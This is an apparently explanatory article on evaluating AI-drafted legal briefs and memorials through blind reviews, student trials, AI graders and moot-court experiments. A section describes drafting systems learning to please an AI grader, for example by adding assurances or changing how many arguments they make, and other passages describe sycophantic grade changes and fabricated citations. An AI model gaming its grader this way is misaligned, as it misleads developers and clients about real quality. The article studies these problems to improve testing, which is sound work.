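For someone testing legal arguments, the main limitation is the task, which was to explain contract law in a paragraph. The professors were asked to spend no more than three minutes writing each answer and to avoid research, as if students were waiting in line, so the AI systems beat hurried experts. Unlike arguments in court, the answers did not have to respond to an opponent or stay faithful to a record, and no client could lose. The judges chose the answer they preferred and did not grade correctness. Only two of the 40 questions were labelled as resting on a false premise, too few to test for sycophancy. The 16 professors were volunteers from 60 invited,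 and top-ranked schools were overrepresented among them compared with the whole group. The 2,918 choices covered only 754 distinct pairs of answers.

### Moskovitz's objection

An appellate lawyer might accept these results and still say that they leave out the difficult part of the job. In *Are AI-generated briefs persuasive?*, published in the California legal newspaper Daily Journal, Moskovitz (2026) accepts that AI can produce well-researched and logically organised appeal briefs, but maintains that experienced appellate lawyers are still better at strategic judgement, persuasion and anticipating the human factors that influence judges. Moskovitz has written books on appeals and directs a team of former appellate judges and research attorneys. He also has a stake in the answer because in July 2026 he launched a coaching service for brief writers that emphasises human judgement over AI,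 according to Daily Journal's *Veteran appellate lawyer launches AI-free brief coaching service* (2026).

The professors' study can't refute him, because it tested answers to questions that someone had already chosen. An appellate lawyer instead has to choose which two or three complaints to raise, out of perhaps a dozen possible ones about a long trial record. His view gets some support from Harvey's finding that even strong models sometimes concede points needlessly or drop good arguments. But it is still an opinion about how two groups of briefs compare, and a blind review could test it.

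The tester would give the same trial record to experienced appellate lawyers and to the AI system, and ask each for an opening brief. Before seeing the briefs, the reviewers would read the record and note which points they would raise themselves. They would then mark each brief's choice of points separately from its prose. If Moskovitz is right, the lawyers' briefs should score clearly higher on choice of points, even where the AI briefs are better written. Testing persuasion and the human factors requires reviewers who have sat as judges, and perhaps a hearing.

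### Law students with and without AI

Rubric marks can also mislead if most of the criteria concern presentation. The best illustration is the randomised trial in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026; first released in March 2025), which tested people working with AI rather than a model alone.

The trial involved 127 law students at the universities of Minnesota and Michigan. According to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*, they analysed a complaint and drafted a client email, a legal memo, a non-disclosure agreement, a motion to consolidate and a persuasive letter about a non-compete clause. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and two with Vincent AI, a legal product with document search. The researchers rotated three groups of students through these conditions, so that every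 task was done under all three and a stronger group could not give one tool an advantage throughout.

Graders marked the work blind. The trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), specifies that law professors use detailed rubrics to score the work from 1 to 7 on each of five criteria. The criteria are accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism, and overall quality is the average of the five scores. The registration is dated 20 December 2024, about six weeks after the students had finished, so it doesn't prove that the researchers fixed these criteria before they received the work.

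Both tools raised overall quality in four of the six tasks. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports gains of about 10 to 28 percent with o1-preview and 8 to 15 percent with Vincent AI. Neither tool improved the non-disclosure agreement. An earlier trial by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

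Neither tool improved accuracy consistently. With o1-preview, accuracy improved when students had to concentrate on one document, the complaint, while Vincent AI made it worse in one task. The overall average can still rise, because three of its five criteria are organisation, clarity and professionalism. If a memo scores 4 on every criterion and AI help adds a point to each of those three, its average rises from 4.0 to 4.6, or 15 percent, though its legal content is no better. The deeper analysis that graders found in three of the o1-preview tasks is more relevant to court work than the overall average. A tester should therefore report each criterion separately.

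Law360 also reports 11 hallucinations in the work done with o1-preview, 3 with Vincent AI and 4 without AI. These are small numbers for roughly 250 pieces of work per condition, and a split as uneven as 11 to 4 would occur about 12 percent of the time even if o1-preview made no difference. The four hallucinations in the unaided work are a reason to audit the human briefs as well.

The trial also measured productivity, defined as quality divided by the minutes each student reported spending, and found gains of 50 to 130 percent in five tasks. That ratio is unsuitable as a pass mark for briefs, because someone who produces work 10 percent worse in half the time counts as 80 percent more productive.

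The tools in this trial are now old. Schwarcz and three colleagues at Minnesota ran another trial with about 100 students. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that newer AI tools improved overall performance by nearly 60 percent.

### Errors that reviewers do not look up

A lawyer who reads a brief without opening the sources can only check it against what she remembers. She will notice a false statement about a famous case, but she has no reason to suspect an invented appeal decision with an ordinary name and a plausible date and holding, or a date misquoted from page 212 of the record.

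In trial runs for the professors' study, a judgement took about 45 seconds once the judge was used to the task, which is enough time to read two paragraphs and react but not to check them. The professors flagged 3.53 percent of AI answers as harmful, but they could only flag problems they noticed, so the true rate of misleading answers may be higher. Part of the gap between AI and professors could even arise because mistakes are harder to spot in a smooth answer.

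A tester can also measure how many errors reviewers miss. After the audit, the tester takes some sound briefs, both human and AI, and plants one serious error in each, such as a changed date or a holding that *Harper v. Dunn* does not contain. If reviewers find 8 out of 10 errors, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent. Finding 40 out of 50 narrows that range to between 66 and 90 percent.

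Adding reviewers helps less than it seems to. If two reviewers each catch 80 percent of serious errors and their misses are unrelated, together they will catch 96 percent. But both can miss a fake case because it is convincing, and if no one looks it up, ten reviewers may be no more likely to catch it than one.

People who open every cited authority should therefore check the sources separately, before the blind review. The tester can leave a brief with a serious error out of the review, since it has already failed. This also protects the blinding, because a reviewer who discovers an invented case will probably guess that AI wrote the brief. The failed briefs must still count as losses in the result. If 10 of a system's 100 briefs fail the source check and the other 90 win 75 percent of their comparisons, the system's overall win rate is about 68 percent.

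## Using AI systems to grade arguments

Three lawyers who each read 313 briefs at two hours a brief need 1,878 hours in total. A developer comparing ten versions of a drafting system would need that much time for every version. An AI grader, a language model that scores or compares legal arguments in place of a human reviewer, can mark thousands of texts in a day at little cost. *BriefMe* used one for this reason. Having a few legal experts rate every output would have been ideal, but most research budgets, including the project's own, can't cover that.

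### Setting up a grader

The tester starts by giving the model written instructions that explain what the text is, which side it argues for, which court it is for, and how strictly to grade it. To grade Reyes's brief, the model also needs her emails, section 12, *Harper v. Dunn* and *Lane v. Pruitt*. A model that has never been given *Lane* will probably not detect that the brief leaves it out.

The AI grader should use the same rubric as the human reviewers, with every level of the scale described in words. If it is asked only for a mark out of ten, it has to choose its own standard. Before giving a mark, it should list each error it finds and the line where the error occurs, so that a lawyer can check the list. When comparing two briefs, it should judge them twice, with the order reversed the second time. The tester records a win if the same brief wins both times, and a lawyer should decide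 if the winner changes.

The tester then compares the grader's marks with lawyers' marks on briefs that were not used to write the instructions. If lawyers have marked 100 briefs, for example, the tester adjusts the instructions using 30 of them, freezes the wording, and runs the grader once on the other 70. Kappa and the full table of passes and failures apply here as they do to two human reviewers, but the most important number is how many briefs the lawyers failed and the grader passed. If the lawyers failed 20 of the 70 and the grader also failed all 20, it could still pass up to 14 percent of bad briefs in the long run. Anyone who later changes the model or the instructions has to repeat the comparison.

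### What a rubric adds

*LP-Eval* (Xu, Lindholm and colleagues, 2026) tested AI graders on legal propositions, which are short statements of what the law is. An example would be the holding of *Harper v. Dunn* that a landlord who can reach a tenant by email may not wait for a postal address. Language models wrote the propositions from 50 paragraphs of decisions by the Court of Justice of the European Union. Two experts, a final-year law student and a research assistant with a doctorate in law, annotated 100 of the propositions, half written by GPT-OSS and half by OLMo 3.

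The experts applied a rubric in three steps. They first checked that each proposition had its required parts, including a statement of a legal norm and not just a fact. They then marked it from 1 to 3 on qualities such as conciseness and fidelity to the source, and finally gave it an overall mark from 1 to 3.

Xu and colleagues had three models grade the propositions with the same rubric. OLMo 3 and Saul, a model trained on legal text, gave every proposition top marks, which made them useless as graders. Agreement between GPT-OSS and the two experts was 0.91 and 0.93, close to the 0.94 between the experts themselves. When GPT-OSS skipped the earlier steps and gave only an overall mark, agreement fell to 0.85.

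These figures are values of Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does, but stays high when nearly all texts get the same mark. Xu and colleagues chose it because the experts gave most propositions the top rating, and kappa can be misleadingly low on such data. But AC1 can also make a grader look better than it is. If experts pass 95 of 100 texts and a grader passes all 100, AC1 is 0.95 and kappa is 0. Reporting both is safer, as is including enough bad briefs in the validation sample to show whether the grader ever fails one.

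Half the paragraphs came from well-established decisions and half from recent ones. The experts' overall marks averaged 2.66 for propositions from the established decisions and 2.35 for those from recent ones, while GPT-OSS's marks showed no significant difference. A grader that misses such a difference could overrate a system's work on recent law, which lawyers' current cases often depend on. GPT-OSS had also written half the propositions it graded, so this was a poor test of its impartiality.

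### High marks for bad judgments

Karp and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, a detailed rubric and the correct answers, but its marks were still far too high. It graded judgments that three models had written for the Polish National Appeal Chamber's exam, and the official committee marked the same judgments. The researchers told GPT-4o to read as critically as a senior judge would and to list the deficiencies behind each mark. To pass, a candidate needs 50 points out of 100 and must not make any fundamental error.

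| Model that wrote the judgment | Legal provisions (of 30): committee | Legal provisions: GPT-4o | Facts (of 30): committee | Facts: GPT-4o | Total (of 100): committee | Total: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 28 | 5 | 27 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | 28 | 8 | 27 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 0 | 28 | 4 | 25 | 8 | 85 |

GPT-4o gave all three judgments comfortable passes. The committee failed all three and said that their fundamental errors would have disqualified them anyway. One judgment bore a date earlier than the appeal it decided, and another dealt with a problem that did not exist in the case. Subtracting a fixed number of points from GPT-4o's marks would not correct them, because they were 51, 60 and 77 points higher than the committee's. GPT-4o's marks also differed by only three points for the two judgments that the committee marked at 37 and 8.

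Karp and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI graders favoured long answers and gave different marks when the wording of their instructions changed. GPT-4o gave its highest mark to Claude's judgment, which was the longest at over 3,500 words, though one text isn't enough to show that length was the reason. The judgments had also looked correct to the committee members at first glance, and they found the faults only when they read more closely.

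Three judgments are a very small sample. The committee also knew that AI had written them, because legal limits on disclosing the exam questions made blinding impossible. Its members maintained that knowing this made no difference, because the judgments were so much worse than human candidates' work. Bias may have lowered the scores, but it is hard to believe that it lowered one from 85 to 8. A current model might be much stricter than GPT-4o, but a tester would have to measure its strictness before relying on it.

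### When the human marks are in doubt

The grader in *BriefMe*, OpenAI's o3-mini, was better at telling good text from bad. It marked section headings for US Supreme Court briefs out of 5, using instructions the researchers based on published guides to brief writing. Each heading sums up an argument in about a sentence. Sentences picked at random from a section averaged 2.1 as headings. The lawyers' real headings averaged 4.0, but the researchers had already removed those that o3-mini marked 3 or lower. One researcher read 105 headings written by models and found it hard to tell the 4s from the 5s, but thought both were clearly better than those marked 3 or below.

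Checking o3-mini against experts was harder. The researchers gave human raters the same instructions, but the raters often disagreed with one another, and some gave reasons so generic or irrelevant that the researchers suspected them of using AI. One author with a relevant background therefore scored the fairness of each mark and its justification from 1 to 5. This author saw paraphrased justifications and was not told who had given each mark. For headings that summarised a section, o3-mini's marks averaged 4.6 for fairness, and the human raters' averages ranged from 2.4 to 4.2. For headings that filled a gap in a table of contents, o3-mini's marks averaged 4.9, and the human raters' averages ranged from 3.1 to 4.3.

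The researchers conclude that o3-mini is more reliable than the human raters. Their check is weaker evidence than agreement between independent marks, because the author who did it saw a justification beside each mark, and language models are good at writing plausible justifications. The author also had a stake in the result, and raters who may have copied from a chatbot are a low standard for comparison. A better check would have had the author mark the headings before seeing anyone else's marks.

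On briefs published since February 2025, too late for the tested models to have trained on them, o3-mini gave GPT-4o's headings an average score of 4.3 and the Supreme Court lawyers' headings 3.5. If o3-mini is a sound grader, GPT-4o, an old model, writes better headings than some of the country's leading advocates. The result could also mean that o3-mini gives higher scores to text written in the style of a language model.

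### What persuades a model

It is hard to tell whether an AI grader responds to legal content or to presentation. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* tested this with a contest. Four advocate models wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of 15 real appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The AI judges were these four models and others, run with different amounts of reasoning to make twenty set-ups. Each read the facts and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and named the winner. The advocates got their sides at random, so each would win about half the time if the quality of argument made no difference.

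Persuadability is the distance from that half. If two advocates win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of their *n* contests before a judge, it is

*p* = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

A result of 75 wins to 25 gives a persuadability of 0.25. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, persuadability ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate typically won 58 to 70 percent of the time. In the most unequal pairings, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won 63 to 91 percent of the time, depending on the judge.

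Low persuadability can mean that a model sticks to its own assessment of the case, or that it can't distinguish good arguments from bad ones. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest average persuadability. When the researchers reversed the order of the parties in the contests between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o, GPT-5-nano changed its decision 58 percent of the time, making it no more consistent than random choice. Yet it chose the first party in 51 percent of trials, so checking only for a general bias towards the first text would not have revealed the problem. The most consistent judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, still changed its decision in 11 percent of trials.

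An AI grader should also grade each text in a new conversation. In a side experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 decided a case from the facts alone and then received an argument for the other side. The model changed its decision in 11 or 18 percent of trials when the argument came in a fresh prompt, depending on how much reasoning it could do, but in 55 or 66 percent when the same argument came as a reply to its decision. If a tester disputes a grade in the same chat, the new grade may therefore reflect sycophancy more than the quality of the brief.

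The two law graduates, who agreed only slightly more often than chance, compared arguments for the same side. This is how often each advocate's argument won:

| Advocate | First graduate (%) | Second graduate (%) | Standing with the AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 66 | 59 | Strongest |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57 | 44 | Middle |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33 | 48 | Middle |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 49 | Weakest |

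Both graduates put GPT-5.1 first, as the AI judges did, though its lead was statistically significant for only one graduate. Neither put GPT-4o last. The AI judges' scores evidently reflected something that the graduates did not notice or did not value. It may have been real quality, since the two graduates hardly agreed with each other and are therefore a poor standard, but it may also have been a writing style that AI models score highly.

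The researchers tested indirectly whether legal content affects the judges. They assumed that models know American law better than Irish law, so the stronger advocate's advantage should differ between the two countries if content matters. The difference was statistically significant in 13 of 40 judge set-ups (20 judges, each with two sets of arguments). Chance would produce about two such results, so content probably affects some judges. The test is too indirect to rule out an effect in the other 27 set-ups.

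In a more direct test, an advocate model argued against itself. One version had a summary of the real lawyers' arguments, and the other had only the facts. The version with the summary won more often in all eight pairings of advocate and judge, with win rates from 51 to 68 percent, but the difference was statistically significant in only one pairing. Legal content therefore has some effect, but nobody has measured how it compares with the effect of presentation.

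### Learning to please the grader

An AI grader becomes less reliable once a developer uses it to improve the system it marks. The developer may generate 20 drafts and keep the one with the highest mark, or train the model with the marks as a reward. Both methods favour whatever raises the mark, including features that would not help in court.

Those features differ between graders. In the contests between advocate models, the side that made more separate arguments won 55 to 59 percent of the time before the Qwen judges, but only 43 to 45 percent before Gemini 3 Pro. These are correlations. Still, a system tuned on a Qwen grader could easily learn to make more arguments and one tuned on Gemini could learn to make fewer, and neither habit would give Reyes a better answer about her email address.

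Choosing the draft with the highest mark can exaggerate progress. Suppose a brief's mark is the sum of its real quality and how well it suits the grader's taste, and that these vary independently across drafts, each following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest-marked of 20 drafts will then score about 13 points above average, but only half of that gain will come from better quality.

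Training can be worse than selection because the system may start writing things that no earlier version wrote, such as a sentence assuring the reader that the brief has dealt with all adverse authority. The agreement the tester measured on earlier drafts does not show how the grader will mark such text. None of these four studies trained an advocate in this way, so the size of the effect on legal arguments is unknown. Until someone measures it, lawyers should mark the final test, and the tester should ask the developer which graders it used during development.

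### A first filter

AI graders are better suited to rejecting drafts than to approving them. During development, wrongly rejecting a good draft does little harm, but a bad brief that passes could end up in court. Suppose a developer has 1,000 drafts, 400 of them bad, and the grader rejects 300 of the bad ones and 60 of the good ones. A lawyer then has 640 drafts to read instead of 1,000, which saves 720 hours at two hours per draft. About 16 percent of the remaining drafts are bad, so the lawyer still has to read them.

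Using an AI system to grade legal arguments works only if the tester has measured how closely it agrees with lawyers on the same task. Good results on headings or one-sentence propositions are weak evidence that the system can grade full briefs. Validating a grader against lawyers who barely agree with each other is also pointless.

If lawyers can't read every draft that passes, they should at least read all those near the pass mark, where a small grading error changes the result, and a random sample of the clear passes. GPT-4o gave the three Polish judgments 85 to 90 points when the pass mark was 50, so a lawyer who checked only the narrow passes would have missed all three. If lawyers read a random sample of 60 clear passes and find none bad, up to about 5 percent of the clear passes could still be bad.

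The grader should come from a different model family than the system it grades, because a model may favour writing that resembles its own. This reduces the risk of bias but doesn't remove it. Judge models from several developers consistently rated GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, but neither of the two law graduates did. AI graders can agree because they share preferences that lawyers don't, so a second AI grader can't replace human review.

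Filtering drafts with the grader can also distort the final test. If a firm will run the grader on every real draft, the test should cover the drafting system and the grader together. Otherwise, the 150 briefs need to come straight from the drafting system, because removing the worst ones first would make the measured error rate lower than the one clients will face.

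## Entering AI-written pleadings in a moot competition

Lawyers' reading time is the most expensive part of a blind review, but in a written moot competition volunteers already provide it. Every team writes about the same invented dispute under the same word limits, and judges mark the memorials without knowing who wrote them. With the organisers' consent, a tester can add AI-written memorials and compare their marks with those of many human teams, without putting a real client's case at risk.

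The main experiment of this kind took place in the Philip C. Jessup International Law Moot Court Competition, run by the International Law Students Association (ILSA). Teams of two to five students argue a dispute between two invented states as if before the International Court of Justice. ILSA sets a new problem each year, so a model that finished training before the problem's release can't have seen other people's answers to it.

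### How Jessup judges mark a memorial

Each team writes one memorial for the state that brings the case and one for the state that defends it. *The 2026 Philip C. Jessup International Law Moot Court Competition Official Rules* limits the argument section to 9,500 words, including footnotes. Teams submit both memorials by one deadline, before they see any opponent's work, so they have to anticipate the other side's points but never have to respond to arguments an opponent has actually made.

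In its *Guide for Judging Memorials*, ILSA asks each judge to give 10 to 20 points on each of five criteria, for a total of 50 to 100. The criteria include the extent and use of research, clarity and organisation, and style, grammar and citation. An average memorial should get 75, and one that deserves an award should usually get 90 or more. Judges use a mark below 60 to tell a team that it did not put in enough effort. ILSA's *Memorial Scoresheet* describes marks in the 80s as "very good", and ILSA tells judges that a mark of 100 is extremely rare.

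Judges also receive a confidential memorandum on the facts and legal issues, so they know which points a good memorial should raise. Under the 2026 rules, ILSA tries to have at least four judges mark each memorial before the national and regional rounds and five before the International Rounds. It instructs them to mark the quality of the work and ignore which side has the better case. This is a sensible precaution, since Justice Blackmun may have given higher grades to arguments he agreed with, but an instruction can't remove that problem entirely. Not all the judges are experienced lawyers, since ILSA also accepts students who already hold a law degree.

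Actual marks are well above the guide. ILSA's *2025 White & Case International Rounds Final Memorial Scores* (2025) lists 152 teams, and the middle team averaged 83.3 points per memorial. A team that got exactly 75 for both memorials would have tied for 138th place. Only 9 of the 304 memorials averaged 90 or more, and the best got 93. In ILSA's *2026 White & Case International Rounds Final Memorial Scores* (2026), the middle team averaged 82.3.

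### Ten memorials by Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o

In 2024, the Jessup organisers engaged two researchers to test AI systems in the competition, according to ILSA's *Upcoming Webinar* (2025). They were Damien Charlotin, who maintains the database of court decisions on AI errors, and Niccolò Ridi, a lecturer in international law at King's College London. In *GenAI as an International Lawyer* (2025), Charlotin and Ridi had Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o write ten complete memorials with minimal human intervention. With the organisers' approval, they added the memorials anonymously to the students' submissions, and the judges marked them without knowing that AI had written them.

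The memorials consistently received average to superior scores, and some earned exceptional praise and near-perfect ratings. But in their written comments, the judges also noted factual errors, fabricated citations and superficial legal analysis.

The blinding is the experiment's main strength. The judges had no reason to penalise the AI memorials for their origin, as the Czech participants did when they saw an "AI" label, and they judged as they usually do, with their usual scoresheet. The model also received little human help, so the experiment came close to testing the model alone.

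The scores are harder to interpret. "Average" could mean the 75 in ILSA's guide or the middle of the actual field, and these were more than eight points apart at the 2025 International Rounds. The competition also has national and regional rounds, where the typical memorial is probably weaker because the best teams have not yet been selected. A near-perfect rating is most likely one judge's mark, because an average that high across several judges would have beaten every human memorial at the 2025 International Rounds.

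Ten memorials are also too few to compare the two models. Average marks for individual memorials at those rounds had a standard deviation of about 6 points. If each model wrote five memorials and their marks varied as much as the students' did, one model would have to lead by more than 7 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

Both models date from 2024, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models. Current systems might write deeper analysis and invent fewer authorities, but that is a guess until someone enters them in the competition. Charlotin is also Jessup's national administrator for France. That connection could hardly have influenced judges who did not know AI was involved, but a repeat by outsiders would be welcome.

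### What the judges take on trust

Some of the ten memorials received high marks, and some contained fabricated citations. A single memorial may not have had both, but the marking system makes it quite possible that one did. The table compares what ILSA asks judges to assess with what they would learn only by opening the sources.

| Part of the memorial | What ILSA asks judges to assess | What a judge usually takes on trust |
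|---|---|---|
| Citations | Whether a reader has enough information to locate each authority | That the authority exists |
| Use of authority | Whether there is enough of it, whether it carries weight, and whether the team padded the list | That each source supports the point |
| Facts | Whether the memorial distorts the agreed facts or adds unsupported ones | Very little, because the judge has the problem to hand |
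| Weaknesses | Whether the memorial openly deals with problems of law and fact | That the team has not left out an adverse decision the judge doesn't know |

A fabricated citation can appear to satisfy the first test. If a footnote gives an author, journal, volume and page, it seems complete, and only someone who looks for the article will discover that it does not exist. An invented authority can even raise the mark for research, because a model can make it fit the argument perfectly, while a real case usually differs in some awkward way.

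Judges can't realistically check every citation. If each footnote took five minutes to verify, a memorial with 100 footnotes would take more than eight hours. The judges in Charlotin and Ridi's experiment did notice some fabricated citations, perhaps because they knew the field well or looked up a source that seemed odd. Their comments therefore show that some citations were false, but not how many.

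Even a judge who finds the fake authorities has limited power to lower the total. If she gives a memorial the minimum of 10 for research because its key authorities don't exist, but 19 on each of the other four criteria, the total is 86, which is above the middle of the 2025 field. The official penalties make little difference. Under the ILSA rules, a memorial loses one point for an improper citation, up to five points in total, and the table of penalties has no separate entry for invented authorities.

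By contrast, Karp and colleagues report that the committee for the Polish National Appeal Chamber exam failed all the AI-written judgments because of legal errors, even though it thought they did exceptionally well on style and language.

A newer Jessup rule could make fabricated citations harder to detect from the marks. Since 2026, ILSA has discarded any memorial mark that is 15 or more points from the average of the marks received. Suppose four judges give a memorial 90, and a fifth looks up the footnotes, finds three invented cases and gives it 60. The average is 84, so the fifth mark is 24 points away and ILSA removes it, along with all record of it. The memorial's average returns to 90. ICC Moot's *Overview Changes Rules of Procedure 2026* (2025) contains a similar 15-point rule for an international criminal law competition. These rules usefully protect students from an eccentric judge,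 but a tester should keep every mark and find out why the low one was low.

### How much of a mark is luck

Judges disagree even when nobody has invented anything. Suppose the marks that different judges would give the same memorial have a standard deviation of 8 points, and three judges mark each memorial. If their errors are independent, the difference between two memorials' averages has a standard error of

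8 × √(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 6.5 points

A 5-point lead is then weak evidence that one memorial is better, because two equally good memorials would end up at least 5 points apart about 44 percent of the time. About 20 judges would have to mark each memorial for a 5-point lead to be clear evidence.

The figure of 8 points is an assumption, but the Jessup results suggest that it is realistic. At the 2025 International Rounds, KU Leuven got 81.2 for one memorial and 92.2 for the other, and University College London got 92 and 81.4. About 40 percent of teams had a gap of 5 points or more between their two memorials, and the typical gap (the root mean square) was 6 points. If every team's two memorials were equally good and five judges marked each, that would imply a standard deviation of about 9.5 points for a single judge. Some of the gaps must reflect real differences in quality, so the true standard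 deviation is probably lower.

Part of this noise comes from judges who are consistently generous or strict. Cheng and Farmer (2013), in *A Normalized Scoring Model for Law School Competitions*, measured it in Vanderbilt Law School's internal moot of 2012, where 160 students each argued twice before panels of three drawn from 73 judges. Many judges found the organisers' detailed rubrics frustrating, and one refused to use them and gave only a total score. Judges also disagreed about what "average" meant, and most saw too few students to adjust their standards.

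Cheng and Farmer broke each mark into parts:

mark = overall average + student's ability + judge's generosity + effects of the side argued + random error

Software can separate students' ability from judges' generosity because each student faced several judges and many judges marked several students. If a judge gives low marks to students whom other judges rated highly, the model attributes much of the shortfall to that judge. The model also assumes that ability and generosity each follow a normal distribution centred on zero, which prevents extreme estimates based on only a few marks. Subtracting each judge's average would work less well, because a judge who happened to see three weak students would look strict and the correction would raise those students' marks too far.

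Judges varied a great deal in how generously they scored. Estimates of their generosity had a spread of 5.6 points and ranged from 14.9 points below average to 10.8 above. The side a student argued mattered less. Students who argued for the petitioner scored about half a point lower, and those who argued the side they had briefed scored about 2.2 points higher. These figures are for oral argument, and written marks may vary less because judges can reread a brief.

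A tester can remove the effect of differences in judges' generosity by having the same judges mark both memorials in a comparison. If the 8-point spread consists of 5.6 points of generosity and 5.7 points of other noise (the two combine as squares), the standard error for three judges falls from 6.5 to 4.7 points. The tester can also fit the same kind of model to the whole competition and add a term for AI authorship, which estimates how many points AI memorials gain or lose after the correction for generosity. Cheng and Farmer warn that their method needs a statistician and that closely ranked students can change places when the software runs again, so it can't resolve small differences.

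None of these methods helps if no judge opens a footnote.

### A better experiment

A repeat should have more entries. If their marks vary as much as the students' did, the margin of error on one system's average mark would be about 2 points with forty memorials, compared with nearly 4 with ten. The memorials should cover several years' problems or several competitions, since those on one problem may share the same mistake. The tester should decide the number beforehand and submit every memorial the system produces, with a log of any human help. Putting the text into the competition's template counts as help, but is worth allowing because formal defects can make a memorial impossible to evaluate. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* left drafting out of its comparison after graders had this problem with a pilot draft.

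The human baseline also needs care, because students now use AI. ICC Moot lets teams use it for research and grammar checks, but bans them from using it to generate the memorial's content. IISL's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), for a competition in space law, accepts that AI can help students with research, language and complex material. A memorial from a 2026 student team may therefore be partly the work of a language model. The tester can ask teams to declare their AI use in a statement withheld from the judges, and can include some memorials written under supervision without AI. Older memorials avoid this problem, but the model being tested may have been trained on them.

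Each judge should mark both AI and human memorials for the same side, giving separate marks for legal content and presentation. Judges should also write short notes, such as "case not found" or "analysis shallow", which were among the examples given to graders in *Are LLMs Court-Ready?*. The notes should also list the sources the judge opened, so that the tester can tell a citation that passed a check from one that nobody checked.

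Once the marks are final, people who have not seen them should audit every citation in the AI memorials and in a sample of the human ones. Memorials with faulty citations have to stay in the competition until then, because one purpose is to find out whether judges mark them down. Suppose 12 of the 40 AI memorials contain a fabricated citation and average 84 points, while the other 28 average 85. The marks would be almost useless for detecting fabrication. Auditing all 40 AI memorials would take about 333 hours if each has 100 footnotes and each footnote takes five minutes to check.

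The organisers have to agree to all of this. The Jessup rules forbid using the current problem for any purpose other than the competition, and submitted memorials belong to ILSA, which must consent before anyone republishes them. The judges' consent is harder to get. They volunteer to help students, and their comments on an AI memorial would not do that. Forty extra memorials with five judges each would add 200 readings to the roughly 1,500 that the 2025 International Rounds required. But if the organisers tell judges which memorials are by AI, the review is no longer blind. A reasonable compromise is to ask judges when they register whether they accept that some memorials may be by AI, without saying how many or which, and to tell them afterwards.

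The experiment could also be unfair to students. Memorial marks count towards who wins each preliminary match, so AI memorials should not appear in the rankings. A judge who suspects AI everywhere might also mark down a student who writes smoothly. It would be safer to run the experiment after the competition, with copies of the students' memorials and different judges. Charlotin and Ridi's conditions were more natural because their judges were marking a real competition, but a separate round could not affect any student's result.

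### An AI-written arbitration award

Another moot experiment tested AI's ability to write an arbitration award, the decision that ends an arbitration. The University of Pretoria's law faculty accepted an invitation to have ChatGPT write one for a moot at the 2024 Johannesburg Arbitration Week. In *Humans v machine*, Baboolal-Frank, Papadopoulos and Schoeman (2025) compared ChatGPT's award issue by issue with one written by a panel of expert arbitrators on the same case. They conclude that AI promises "unprecedented efficiency and accuracy" in legal practice if both legal education and practice change substantially.

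One pair of awards is little evidence for a general claim about accuracy. If a dispute has two possible outcomes, a system that chose at random would agree with the panel half the time. When the system and the panel disagree, the panel may be wrong. A stronger test would use many disputes and have several panels decide each one separately, to show how often human arbitrators agree.

The experiment also tested deciding cases rather than arguing them. An arbitrator chooses between arguments that both sides have supplied, while an advocate has to find the arguments for one side and anticipate the opponent's. If ChatGPT had to decide the deposit dispute, it would find in Cole's papers the objection that Reyes gave him no new address until 20 June. A system drafting Reyes's brief would have to identify that objection itself.

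## Testing oral argument with replayed hearings and simulated judges

At a hearing, a judge can question the advocate, which she can't do when marking a written memorial, and one good question may expose a gap that fluent prose had hidden. A tester can take questions from the transcript of a real hearing, have a language model play the judge, or have people act as judges in a practice hearing. Transcripts and models are much cheaper than people, but both can make a weak advocate look strong.

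### Replaying *Williams v. Reed*

In July 2025, Unikowsky ran a simple replay test using *Williams v. Reed*, which he had argued in the US Supreme Court the previous October. The case concerned whether people who sue under a federal civil-rights statute must first go through a state's administrative process. He gave Claude Opus 4 the briefs, key precedents and a few tips on arguing before the justices, then published its answers to their questions alongside the transcript of his own argument. He also made an audio version in which a synthetic voice read Claude's answers between recordings of the justices' questions.

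He concluded that a robot lawyer would be an above-average Supreme Court advocate. He found all the answers clear, coherent and directly responsive, and several made arguments he had not thought of. But he also mentioned a few places, without saying how many, where Claude didn't understand the point of a question, which is hard to reconcile with every answer being responsive. He left it to readers to decide whether Claude had done better than he had.

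Unikowsky used his own case because he thought another lawyer might take the experiment the wrong way, but this meant he was judging his own answers against Claude's. He knew which answers were his, and he knew the case so well that he could fill the gaps in a vague answer without noticing them. "Above average" also implies a comparison with many advocates, and he had only one. Unikowsky praised Claude for fending off hostile questions, but *Above the Law* objected that doing this without stumbling sounded like mechanically perfected nonsense. A reviewer who had the case record and didn't know who gave each answer could find out which of them was right about any given answer.

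The model's training may also have helped it. Claude Opus 4 came out about seven months after the hearing, so its training data could have included the public transcript, with Unikowsky's own answers.

Justice Elena Kagan's praise for Claude's "exceptional job" was about an earlier experiment, although Ho and Martin mention it in connection with this one. According to Above the Law's *Elena Kagan Praises Artificial Intelligence*, after the Court decided *Smith v. Arizona*, Unikowsky asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to analyse the Confrontation Clause, which lets criminal defendants confront the witnesses against them. Her remark is therefore not evidence of how well Claude argued *Williams v. Reed*.

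### Questions that follow someone else's answers

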